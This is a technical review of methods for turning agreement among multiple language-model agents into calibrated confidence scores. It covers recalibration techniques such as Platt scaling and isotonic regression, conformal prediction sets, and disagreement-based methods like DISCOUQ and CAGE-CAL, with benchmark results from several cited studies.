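One answer from another model beat ten from the same model on three of the four tests. Because the score has only two values, its AUROC equals one half plus half the difference between how often the checker agrees with right answers and how often it agrees with wrong ones. The checkers agreed with right answers more often than with wrong ones, by about 80 percentage points on GSM8K and about 51 on MMLU.

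However, these averages cover only pairs in which the checker was more than five percentage points more accurate than the model it checked. Some gaps were much larger. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 90% of the problems, checked a Llama model that solved 37%. A checker that is always right would give a perfect AUROC, since it would agree with every right answer and no wrong ones. The results in the table therefore partly reflect how accurate the checkers were, and an operator who can run a much better model on every question could simply use its answers.

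Some of Gorbett and Jana's other results suggest that a checker's difference from the first model matters as well as its strength. They also had the checker read the first model's answer and measured how low a probability the checker assigned to the wording. On MMLU, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the first model's own uncertainty about its words. The size of the accuracy gap between the two models made no detectable difference. On TriviaQA, however, stronger checkers did better. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, with accuracies only one percentage point apart, the AUROC fell to 0.42, worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that the two models share. They did not test any checker weaker than the model it checked.

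## The case that votes rank answers well but must be rescaled

A voting filter only has to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, and agreement among the agents mostly ranks them well. Converting agreement into probabilities is a separate problem, which many researchers consider easier. They measure how often the majority was right at each vote share on questions with known answers, then use those frequencies in place of the raw scores. This approach assumes that the raw scores are wrong only in scale.

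### Same ranking, different calibration error

Jiang's DISCOUQ experiment gives this view some of its best support. The five role-prompted copies of Qwen3.5-27B answered 2,750 questions from four benchmarks:

- 687 yes/no questions from StrategyQA, which take several unstated steps of reasoning
- 746 questions from three subjects of MMLU (logical fallacies, philosophy and professional medicine)
- 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA
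- 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge

Jiang scored each majority answer by vote share and by the entropy score:

| | StrategyQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, vote share | 0.647 | 0.841 | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.770 |
| AUROC, entropy score | 0.647 | 0.837 | 0.798 | 0.794 | 0.769 |
| ECE, vote share | 0.095 | 0.114 | 0.037 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| ECE, entropy score | 0.338 | 0.205 | 0.096 | 0.185 | 0.206 |

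The two scores rank the answers almost equally well, but the calibration error of the entropy score is more than twice as large.

The rankings agree because the scores nearly always put the votes in the same order. On yes/no questions, the order must be the same. With more options, the scores can order votes such as 3–2 and 3–1–1 differently, which explains the small gaps on MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

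AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to them doesn't change it, though almost any such function changes the ECE.

The entropy score does badly on ECE because its formula does not estimate the probability of being right. On a yes/no question, it gives a 4–1 vote a confidence of 0.28, which would be accurate only if such majorities did much worse than a coin toss. With four options, the same vote scores a more plausible 0.64. Consistent with this difference, the error is largest on the yes/no benchmark.

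After rescaling, the difference disappears on StrategyQA. A table of how often 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes were right gives the same three probabilities whether it is indexed by vote share or by entropy score. The gap between 0.095 and 0.338 therefore reflects the choice of scale, not the quality of the evidence.

Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, provide a similar case with a different kind of entropy. They measured how uncertain a single model was about each next fragment of text, averaged this over the whole response to get $H$, and set confidence to $1/(1+H)$. An entropy of 1 in natural logarithms gives a confidence of 0.50, but the same entropy in bits is 1.44 and gives 0.41. Over 30 combinations of model and benchmark, the mean ECE was 0.391, ranging from 0.018 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K to 0.899 for Llama-3.1-8B on the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics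 competition. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a "monotone surrogate mapping, not a true posterior probability".

If a score's scale is easy to correct but its ranking of answers is not, a miscalibrated score that ranks well should be more useful than a calibrated one that ranks badly. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found such a pair, though they tested only one small model and did not use votes. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state had an AUROC of about 0.88 and an ECE of 0.22. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.07 but separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. The classifier was far more useful for deciding which answers to accept without review. A fitted curve could reduce the classifier's ECE, but no increasing curve could improve the ranking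 of the stated confidence.

### Why agreement can understate accuracy

Vote share is more natural to read as a probability than the entropy score, but it can still be poorly calibrated. On ARC-Challenge, Jiang reports an accuracy of 96% and an ECE of 0.089 for vote share. Overconfidence can explain at most 0.04 of that error, because confidence cannot exceed 1 and only 4% of the answers were wrong. The rest must come from underconfidence.

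One reason vote shares need rescaling is that errors can scatter across many wrong answers. Suppose 20 agents answer a ten-option question, each is right half the time, and the errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong options. On average, the right answer gets ten votes and each wrong option gets about one. The most common answer therefore has a vote share near 0.5 but is right more than 99% of the time. If there were only one wrong option, all the errors would go to it, and the most common answer would be right only half the time, even though its average vote share would be slightly higher, at 0.59.

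Condorcet's reasoning about margins explains the difference. With two options and $p = 0.5$, a vote carries no information, because an agent is equally likely to choose the right answer or the wrong one. With nine wrong options, an agent chooses the right answer with probability 0.5 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.056. Each extra vote that one answer has over another therefore multiplies the odds in its favor by 9. Suppose the leading answer has five of the 20 votes, seven others have two each, and one has a single vote. The leading answer's vote share is 0.25, but its probability of being right is 0.99 if all ten options were equally likely beforehand.

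Huang and colleagues call the real version of this "diversity-induced under-confidence". They identify it when the panel is right more often than its vote share suggests and the strongest competing answer has little support. Their clearest example is GSM8K, where agents that make different arithmetic errors arrive at different wrong numbers.

Real errors are much less scattered than those in the example. Wrong answers tend to gather on a few tempting options, and agents tend to fail on the same questions. Averaged over the five benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used, a single agent was right 54.7% of the time and the majority of 20 independent agents 64.3%, whereas the idealized panel goes from 50% to over 99%.

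Vote share also understates accuracy when a question has several right answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of asking a model 20 times for an over-the-counter headache drug. Six responses name acetaminophen, twelve name ibuprofen and two are wrong. Ninety percent of the responses are right, but the largest group has a share of only 0.6, and a system that returned acetaminophen would report a confidence of 0.3. If the question had been which active ingredient Tylenol contains, the 18 right responses would have given the same answer, and the confidence would have been 0.9.

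To measure the effect, they built a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. The questions come from the same templates, for example "name one person who received this award between these years", with the range of years controlling the number of answers. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B, with confidence measured as agreement among repeated samples, were:

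| Correct answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Mean agreement (%) | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |

Agreement slightly overstates accuracy on questions with one right answer and understates it by 26 percentage points on questions with six. As the number of right answers rose, agreement fell nearly three times as much for the 70-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family. Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's wider knowledge, which gives it more right answers to alternate between.

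In the same experiment, agreement had an AUROC of 80.2% on single-answer questions. The AUROC fell to 75.3% when all four kinds of question were mixed, because many right answers to the multi-answer questions now ranked below wrong answers to the others. Rescaling agreement with an increasing function can't fix this ranking, because it keeps the answers in the same order. A separate curve for each number of right answers would help, but a system in use rarely knows how many right answers a question has.

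### How recalibration works

Recalibration needs a set of questions that have known answers and were not used to build the panel. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which made the topic prominent in modern machine learning, assumes that these questions come from the same distribution as the ones the panel will be asked later. The panel answers each question, which gives a vote share $s$ for the majority answer and a mark $y$ for whether that answer is correct. Recalibration methods differ in how they use these pairs to fit a function that rescales the vote share.

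**Histogram binning** is the simplest rescaling method. It divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the fraction of answers in its bin that are correct. For a small panel, each possible vote share can have its own bin, so the result is a short lookup table.

**Platt scaling** fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a z + b)}}$$

The input $z$ is either the raw score or its log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. Ordinary logistic regression on this one input chooses $a$ and $b$ to make the observed marks as probable as possible. The slope $a$ stretches or compresses the scores, and $b$ shifts them. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) shows how strong the effect of this rescaling can be.

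*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* reports one fit with a slope of 0.25 on the log-odds and an intercept of −0.45, which turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.52. When the confidence is a vote share, the log-odds are infinite for a unanimous panel, so one must either use the raw share as input or first lower a share of 1 slightly.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability, so the curve need not be S-shaped. It starts with the fraction of right answers at each score. Wherever a score has a lower fraction than the score just below it, the method merges the two groups and assigns both their combined fraction, repeating until the fractions never fall as the score rises. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that the method can correct any distortion that preserves order, but overfits more easily than Platt scaling.

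**Scaling-binning** combines a curve with bins. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, split the labelled questions into three parts. They fit a curve, such as Platt's, to the first part and use the second to choose bins that each hold about the same number of questions. They use the third to compute the curve's average value in each bin, then replace every score in the bin with that average. Histogram binning averages the marks instead, which are 0 or 1 and therefore much noisier than the values of a smooth curve.

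Suppose a five-agent panel has answered 100 labelled questions. The table shows what each method would output, with two bins for scaling-binning and, for simplicity, the same 100 questions in all three of its steps:

| Vote share | Questions | Right | Histogram binning | Isotonic | Platt | Scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
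| 0.8 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Histogram binning uses the observed frequencies directly, so it assigns a higher confidence to a share of 0.4 than to a share of 0.6. That reversal is probably noise, since six right answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85. Isotonic regression merges the two groups (16 right out of 30) and gives them the same score. Platt scaling keeps all four scores distinct and in order, but it does so by fitting an S-shaped curve that can depart from the observed frequencies. Scaling-binning with so few bins gives three different vote shares the same score, which loses some of the ranking.

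Scaling-binning also needs less labelled data than histogram binning. Kumar and colleagues show that, to reach a calibration error of $\epsilon$ with $B$ distinct output values, histogram binning needs a number of labelled questions proportional to $B/\epsilon^2$, while scaling-binning needs roughly $1/\epsilon^2 + B$. Ignoring constants, for ten values and an error of 0.05, histogram binning needs 4,000 questions and scaling-binning needs 410.

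Their other main result concerns errors that cancel within a bin. This is a particular problem when a Platt curve is fitted to a continuous score, because the curve can output infinitely many values. When they recalibrated an image classifier with Platt scaling, they estimated a calibration error of about 0.02 using the usual 15 bins, but the true error was at least twice that. Small panels can produce only a few different scores, so they mostly avoid this problem even after Platt scaling.

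The choice of rescaling method often matters little. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) compared Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning on models that revise code, and found that switching between them changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03.

### Recalibrating a panel of twenty

Huang and colleagues ran the fullest test on panels. Their twenty agents combine four open models of modest size (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4) with five prompting styles. One style asks for the answer alone, and the others ask the model to reason step by step, plan first, state the general principle, or recall similar problems. The agents answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks: TriviaQA, GSM8K, TruthfulQA (with free answers instead of multiple choice), MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with up to ten options) and BIG-Bench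 Hard (23 difficult reasoning tasks).

Huang and colleagues set aside a fifth of each benchmark, 100 questions, for fitting the recalibration methods and another fifth for testing them. The results, in percent, are averages over three runs and five communication patterns, one of which is independent voting:

| Benchmark | AUROC, raw | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic | ECE, scaling-binning |
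|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.9 | 11.4 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 71.2 | 25.2 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K | 83.0 | 18.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 66.2 | 23.9 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean | 72.8 | 18.0 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.0 |

A hundred labelled questions per benchmark were enough to cut the mean calibration error by more than half. As expected, Platt scaling left the AUROC unchanged at 72.8%, while isotonic regression and scaling-binning, which merge some scores, lowered it to 71.7% and 72.6%.

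This is good evidence that the scale of vote share can be corrected, but weaker evidence that the corrected score is useful. Raw vote share had a mean Brier score of 19.0%, which Platt scaling lowered to 14.8%. But a constant score equal to the panel's accuracy on each benchmark, with no information about individual questions, would have had a Brier score of about 16%, judging by the accuracies that Huang and colleagues report. Raw vote share was therefore worse than the constant, and recalibrated vote share was only slightly better. On MMLU-Pro, the recalibrated score was barely better than the constant, at 24.3% against roughly 24.6%.

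Recalibration can even do slight harm. Scaling-binning gave the lowest mean ECE, but on TriviaQA it raised the Brier score from 12.1% to 12.3%.

### Sets of answers instead of probabilities

Conformal prediction uses the same labelled questions but outputs a set of answers instead of a probability for each one. It guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. This rate is called coverage, a term also used for the share of questions that a filter answers.

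Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied it to a panel of three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The agents debate over four rounds, and in each round every agent states a probability for every option. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Average the agents' stated probabilities for each option, which gives a pooled probability.
2. For each labelled question, compute 1 minus the pooled probability of the right answer. A high value means that the panel gave the truth little credit.
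3. Choose a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, sort the $n$ values from smallest to largest, and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new question, return every option whose pooled probability is at least $1 - \hat{q}$.

With 99 labelled questions and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off is the 95th smallest value. If that value is 0.90, the set for a new question contains every option with a pooled probability of at least 0.10. If the set has one member, the system may act on that answer. Larger sets go to a person, who sees which options remain plausible.

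The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. This holds however poorly calibrated the agents are, as long as the labelled and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Exchangeability makes the new question's value equally likely to fall at any rank among the labelled questions' values, so it lands beyond the cut-off at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. In tests on eight subjects of MMLU-Pro and two other benchmarks, with $\alpha = 0.05$, the sets contained the right answer between 93.0% and 97.6% of the time.

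The guarantee holds even when the agents perform poorly, but the sets become large. By the final round, the average set had 1.01 members in mathematics and 6.91 out of ten options in law, which gives a person very little information.

The coverage guarantee is an average over all questions and does not apply to single-answer sets in particular. With 95% coverage, a quarter of the single answers could be wrong if a fifth of the sets have one member and all the misses fall among them. The guarantee also fails if the system stops at the first round that produces a single answer, because the stopping point then depends on the data.

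Wang, Xie and colleagues pooled stated probabilities rather than votes, and plain votes would fit the method poorly. If each option's share of the votes replaced its pooled probability, and the right answer received no votes on more than about 5% of the labelled questions, $\hat{q}$ would be 1 and every set would have to contain every option, including those nobody voted for. Stated probabilities avoid this as long as agents give some small probability to answers they reject.

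They also make it possible to doubt a unanimous panel. In the 586 cases where the three agents ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer, the method returned more than one option 81.9% of the time, compared with 31.9% when they agreed on the right answer. A simple rule that accepts an answer only if its pooled probability reaches 0.95 did about as well, flagging 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and say the method's real advantages are the guarantee and the list of remaining options.

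The stage at which votes enter can also affect coverage. In *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026), averaging four scoring functions and then calibrating the result kept coverage within one percentage point of the target on all seven datasets. Coverage from a majority-vote rule over the same four functions fell short of its 80% target.

### The limits of a fitted curve

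Every method here depends on labelled questions, and reusing a curve fitted to other data is a poor substitute. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied Platt scaling to the averaged forecasts of a group of language models, with a slope of $\sqrt{3}$ taken from earlier work rather than fitted to the new data. The slope pushes forecasts away from 0.5, on the theory that language models' forecasts are too close to it. The Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.152 to 0.154.

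Estimating the accuracy of a particular vote to within five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 labeled questions with that vote if the accuracy is near 0.8. If the vote occurs on a fifth of all questions, an operator has to label about 1,250. This is feasible for a team that sorts thousands of support tickets a day, but someone who uses a panel for a few unusual questions won't have enough of them and may have no way of knowing the right answers.

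Small panels also produce few distinct scores, which limits an operator's choice of thresholds even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. On StrategyQA, Jiang's agents were unanimous on 47% of the questions, but ranking by vote share let the panel answer only 1.6% of the questions at 90% accuracy. The unanimous answers must therefore have been less than 90% right, since otherwise the panel could have answered all of them at that level. Recalibration would replace their score of 1.00 with their true accuracy, but an operator who needs 90% accuracy would still have no threshold that achieves it.

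Alves and Vermeersch found the same problem with stated confidence, which took only eight distinct values over 10,705 answers. Moving the threshold past one of those values accepts or rejects every answer that has it. More agents would give vote share a finer scale, but every recalibration method would still assign the same confidence to all unanimous votes. Separating the correct ones from the wrong ones requires information beyond the vote count, such as the agents' reasoning or their stated confidence.

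The most serious difficulty is that vote share can be too low on some kinds of question and too high on others. In the data of Huang and colleagues, it mostly understated accuracy on GSM8K, where the panels were right about 95% of the time, and mostly overstated accuracy on the open-ended TruthfulQA, where they were right about a fifth of the time. The overstatement arose partly because agents converged on the same mistakes after reading each other's answers.

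A single curve can't correct vote shares that are too low for some types of question and too high for others. Suppose a 60% vote share means an accuracy of 95% on arithmetic and 25% on questions about common misconceptions, and a system receives equal numbers of each. A curve fitted to the mixture would assign such votes a confidence of 0.60, which is calibrated overall but 35 percentage points too low for arithmetic and 35 too high for misconceptions. If the mixture later shifted towards misconceptions, the curve would also be overconfident overall. Huang and colleagues report low errors after recalibration, but their test questions came from the same benchmarks as the labelled ones, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar material. The remedy is to fit a separate curve for each type of question, but this multiplies the number of labels needed and requires the system to recognize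 the type.

An operator also can't reliably choose a correction from the benchmark alone. On TruthfulQA, raw vote share had an ECE of 25.2% in Huang and colleagues' experiment but only 3.7% in Jiang's, which used a stronger model, kept the agents apart and gave them a list of answers to choose from. When the error is already that small, fitting a correction can easily increase it. Jiang's trained methods, which combine the vote with other features, had ECEs between 3.9% and 7.4% on the same questions. An operator therefore needs labelled questions even to find out whether to correct the raw vote share.

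## The case that a vote count leaves out what matters

Suppose five agents must decide whether the Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure in 1920. Three say yes, because the tower took the record in 1889 and nothing had passed it since. Two say no, because New York was full of skyscrapers by then, but they don't name a taller one. The same agents then answer the question for 1935. Three again say yes, because the tower held the record for decades. Two say no, because the Chrysler Building overtook it in 1930.

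Both votes are 3–2. Someone who read the reasoning would side with the majority on 1920 and with the minority on 1935. Recalibration can't distinguish the two votes, because any function of the vote count gives them the same confidence. Several researchers therefore want to add information to the count.

Suppose that 3–2 majorities are right 60% of the time, and that reading the reasoning would sort them into two equal groups, one right 85% of the time and the other 35%. Giving every such vote a confidence of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. Giving the two groups confidences of 0.85 and 0.35 is also perfectly calibrated, but improves the Brier score to 0.18. On yes/no questions, an operator could also reverse the answers in the weaker group, which would make them right 65% of the time. Lin and colleagues note that in 1983 DeGroot and Fienberg distinguished calibration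 from how well confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, which they called refinement.

Many of the methods below learn from labelled questions, but the papers that introduce them often compare them with a raw vote share that has not been fitted to any labels. A trained method can have a lower ECE simply because training corrected the scale of its confidence scores, as Platt scaling would have done for the vote share. An improvement in ranking correct answers above incorrect ones is better evidence that the added information matters.

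### Scoring the disagreement

Jiang's DISCOUQ tries to measure what a careful reader would notice. Whenever the five agents disagree, the method asks the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, to read all their reasoning and score six features:

- how far the majority and the minority cite the same evidence
- how much new information the minority brings
- how sound the minority's argument is, whether or not its answer is right
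- how confident the majority's wording sounds
- how complex the reasoning is
- whether the two sides part ways early, midway or only at the conclusion

The first five scores run from 0 to 1. For a unanimous vote, the method skips the reading and fills in fixed values, such as 1 for shared evidence and 0 for the strength of the minority's argument.

A logistic regression then turns these features into a probability that the majority answer is right:

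$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_9x_9)}}$$

The nine inputs are the vote share, the five numerical scores and three yes/no indicators for where the two sides diverge. The method is essentially Platt scaling with nine inputs instead of one. Suppose, for illustration, that the strength of the minority's argument has a weight of $w = -2$. Raising the strength from 0.2 to 0.9 multiplies the odds in favour of the majority by $e^{-1.4}$, or about 0.25, which would lower a confidence of 0.60 to 0.27.

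A second version of DISCOUQ replaces the model's scores with geometry. A sentence encoder, a small model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, turns each agent's reasoning into 1,024 coordinates. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so texts with similar content lie close together. Jiang computes seven features:

- the average distance among all five texts
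- the average distance within the majority
- the average distance within the minority
- the distance between the centres of the two groups
- the average distance from the minority's texts to the majority's centre
- the distance from the majority's centre to the centre of all five texts
- the share of the variation that lies along a single direction

These features and the vote share go into a separate logistic regression, which requires no further calls to the language model. A third version feeds both sets of features, along with the agents' stated confidence, into a small neural network.

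Jiang fitted each version on four fifths of a benchmark's questions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated until every question had served as a test. The averages over the four benchmarks were:

| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vote share | 0.770 | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| DISCOUQ, geometry | 0.773 | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| DISCOUQ, scored features | 0.802 | 0.036 | 0.101 |
| DISCOUQ, neural network | 0.790 | 0.042 | 0.106 |

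The geometry version ranks answers almost as well as the raw vote share but has less than half the calibration error. This improvement seems to come from fitting a curve to labelled questions, which suggests that most of the ECE gain from the scored features does too. Jiang doesn't report the ECE of a recalibrated vote share, which would settle the question. Huang and colleagues made this comparison on their own panels of twenty agents and found almost no difference, with an ECE of 7.0% for vote share after scaling-binning and 7.1% for DISCOUQ's features.

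The scored features improved ranking on three of the four benchmarks. AUROC rose from 0.647 to 0.706 on StrategyQA, from 0.841 to 0.870 on MMLU and from 0.798 to 0.867 on TruthfulQA, but fell from 0.796 to 0.766 on ARC-Challenge. The majority was right on 96% of the ARC questions, which left only about 20 errors to learn from, and the uncertainty ranges of the two ARC figures overlap heavily. When Jiang trained the regression on the other three benchmarks instead, it reached 0.801 on ARC, so the lack of errors probably explains the drop.

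The cleanest evidence that identical vote counts can deserve different confidence comes from TruthfulQA, where 243 questions produced a vote of exactly four out of five. Vote share can't rank these questions because they all tie, but DISCOUQ had an AUROC of 0.902 on them.

The gains also extend to weaker majorities. On the 252 MMLU questions where fewer than four agents agreed, AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.814. The majority answer was right 17.9% of the time in the group with the lowest DISCOUQ confidence and 84.6% in the group with the highest. Part of that spread reflects the vote count, since an answer with three votes is more reliable than one with two.

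It is less clear that the gains come from the kind of evidence in the Eiffel Tower example. On StrategyQA, Jiang removed features one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the regression. Removing the confidence of the majority's wording lowered AUROC the most, by 0.023, while removing the vote share lowered it by only 0.007. So the most useful feature was how sure the majority sounded, not what it had found. Among the 3–2 votes on that benchmark, majorities were right 60% of the time when the two sides shared most of their evidence and disagreed only on the conclusion, and 25% of the time when they shared little evidence, though the 25% figure is based on eight questions.

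DISCOUQ should also do little to distinguish correct unanimous votes from incorrect ones, because it gives them all the same fixed features. Jiang nonetheless reports an AUROC of 0.59 for unanimous votes on StrategyQA and credits the agents' stated confidence and features from an earlier analysis. Stated confidence is not among the nine inputs, so it's hard to tell what produced this result. This matters because unanimous votes made up about 41% of the data.

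The ranking seems to carry over to new benchmarks. When Jiang trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth, the mean AUROC was again 0.802, although the AUROC on StrategyQA fell from 0.706 to 0.679. Jiang reports no ECE for this test, so the test doesn't show whether the probabilities also carry over.

The agents used 13,750 calls to answer the 2,750 questions. The reading adds one call for each split vote, or 1,624 in total, but these calls are long and use about 2,800 tokens (fragments of text) per question.

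A more varied panel may provide some of the same information more easily. With Jiang's mixed panel of Qwen and Llama agents, AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.798 to 0.881 for plain vote share and from 0.867 to 0.904 for DISCOUQ, so DISCOUQ's lead fell from 0.069 to 0.023. On StrategyQA, its lead fell from 0.059 to 0.012.

### Letting one model read everything

A model that can judge a disagreement after reading it could also answer the question itself. Jiang tested this with an LLM aggregator, in which a language model receives all five responses, each cut to 1,200 characters, and returns an answer and a confidence in one call. The aggregator takes more calls than DISCOUQ because it also runs on unanimous votes, but it uses half as many tokens per question.

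The aggregator had a mean AUROC of 0.736 on the most divided votes, where fewer than four agents agreed, compared with 0.711 for DISCOUQ. Its advantage can be much larger in practice. On MMLU, an operator who required 95% accuracy could accept 91% of the aggregator's answers, but only 66% of the majority answers ranked by DISCOUQ and 40% of those ranked by vote share.

But these figures measure confidence in different answers. The aggregator can choose an answer other than the majority's, and Jiang scores it on the answer it chose. On MMLU, it was right on at least 90% of all questions, a level the majority vote didn't reach. Its AUROC there was lower than DISCOUQ's, 0.822 against 0.870. The higher coverage must therefore come from better answers, not from confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones.

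The aggregator's probabilities were poorly calibrated. Their mean ECE was 0.098, slightly worse than raw vote share's, and their ECE on StrategyQA was 0.186. An operator could rescale them using labelled questions, as with any other score.

Other work confirms that the reasoning of outvoted agents often contains enough to identify the right answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looks only at cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, so a majority vote scores zero by definition. Its auditing method chose the right answer in 65% of such cases on GSM8K and 82% on AMC, a set of competition math problems. *PoTRE* (2026) reports lower recovery rates of 22% to 41%, depending on the model, for a step that combines the candidate answers into one.

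Overruling majorities also discards some correct answers. The auditing method kept 97.3% of correct majority answers on GSM8K and 91.7% on AMC. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if there is at least one outvoted correct answer for every 24 correct majorities on GSM8K, and at least one for every ten on AMC.

Training can help a model use the content of candidate solutions. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to combine several solutions. On the 2025 AIME problems, single solutions from Qwen3-1.7B were right 35% of the time, a majority vote 45% and the trained aggregator 50%. The aggregator's gains over voting were largest when the leading answer had few votes.

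### Describing how the agents came to agree

Huang and colleagues look for the missing information in the relations among the agents. Twelve votes out of twenty are weaker evidence if the twelve agents share an underlying model or have copied one another. Their method, CAGE-CAL (short for Counterfactual Agent-Graph Calibration), represents a panel as a graph whose nodes are agents and whose links describe how the agents depend on each other. It works as follows:

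1. Run the panel under its communication pattern, and run the same agents on the same question without communication. Build one graph for each run.
2. Describe each agent by 23 numbers. Sixteen summarize the meaning of its answer. The others cover the probability it gave its own wording, whether it supported the majority answer, how popular its answer was, how strongly its successes and failures go with those of other agents, and the size of the panel.
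3. Link pairs of agents. Each link records how closely the two agents' successes and failures matched on the 20 most similar training questions. In the graph of the actual vote, it also records whether one agent could see the other's answer.
4. Add group links, each of which can join many agents at once. They connect agents that share a model family, a prompting style or an answer. The graph of the actual vote also has group links for agents exposed to each other through communication.
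5. Use a neural network to mix each agent's description with those of its neighbours and groups, then condense each graph into one list of numbers. Call these $h^T$ for the actual vote and $h^0$ for the vote without communication.
6. Give a second network $h^T$, $h^0$, the difference $h^T - h^0$ and a label for the benchmark. It outputs the probability that the majority answer is right.

The difference is meant to capture how communication changed the panel. If twelve agents support an answer after a debate, the two graphs look much alike when twelve also supported it before, but differ when only five did. The second network can learn from training whether such shifts usually lead to a correct answer. A debate needs no extra run, because the agents already answer independently in the first round. Other communication patterns may need a separate run.

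Huang and colleagues trained the system on 300 questions from each benchmark and used the recalibration questions to choose among versions and rescale the output. The test results, in percent and averaged over the five communication patterns, were:

| | Vote share, scaling-binning | DISCOUQ's scored features | CAGE-CAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, TriviaQA | 81.3 | 82.2 | 86.1 |
| AUROC, TruthfulQA | 70.8 | 71.9 | 79.7 |
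| AUROC, MMLU-Pro | 62.0 | 64.1 | 77.7 |
| AUROC, GSM8K | 82.9 | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| AUROC, BIG-Bench Hard | 66.0 | 65.9 | 90.5 |
| Mean AUROC | 72.6 | 73.5 | 83.6 |
| Mean ECE | 7.0 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Mean Brier score | 15.0 | 14.4 | 11.2 |

CAGE-CAL improves both scale and ranking, but it improves ranking much more. In Brier score, recalibrated vote share was barely better than a constant confidence (about 16%), but CAGE-CAL is clearly better.

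It is harder to say what produced the gain. Huang and colleagues built the system in stages. A standard classifier using summary statistics of the panel had an AUROC of 74.8%. A network given only the graph of the actual vote reached 81.3%. Adding the graph without communication raised this to 81.9%, and adding the group links raised it to 82.6%. Training that directly penalized the Brier score raised it to 83.6% and accounted for most of the improvement in ECE, from 6.8% to 5.6%.

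The comparison with a panel that didn't communicate, which gives the method its name, therefore added only 0.6 percentage points, less than the variation between repeated runs.

Huang and colleagues attribute the large first step to the relations among agents. I suspect much of it comes from recognizing the type of question, though their experiments don't separate the two explanations. The largest gains occurred on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains 23 different tasks, and MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subject areas. The summaries of the answers' meaning and the agents' record on similar questions both help identify the task. If a panel nearly always succeeds at one task and usually fails at another, knowing the task is enough to rank many answers correctly. This information is legitimate to use, and a vote count leaves it out too, but it doesn't show whether the agents' votes are independent.

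Results from using another language model as a judge fit this suspicion. Huang and colleagues showed a judge the question and the agents' final answers, without their reasoning, and asked for the probability that the majority was right. On TruthfulQA, the judge distinguished right majorities from wrong ones better than vote share did, with an AUROC of 78.5% against 71.2%, presumably because it could assess the answers themselves. But its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 54.9%. Telling the judge how the agents had communicated made little difference to its AUROC or ECE.

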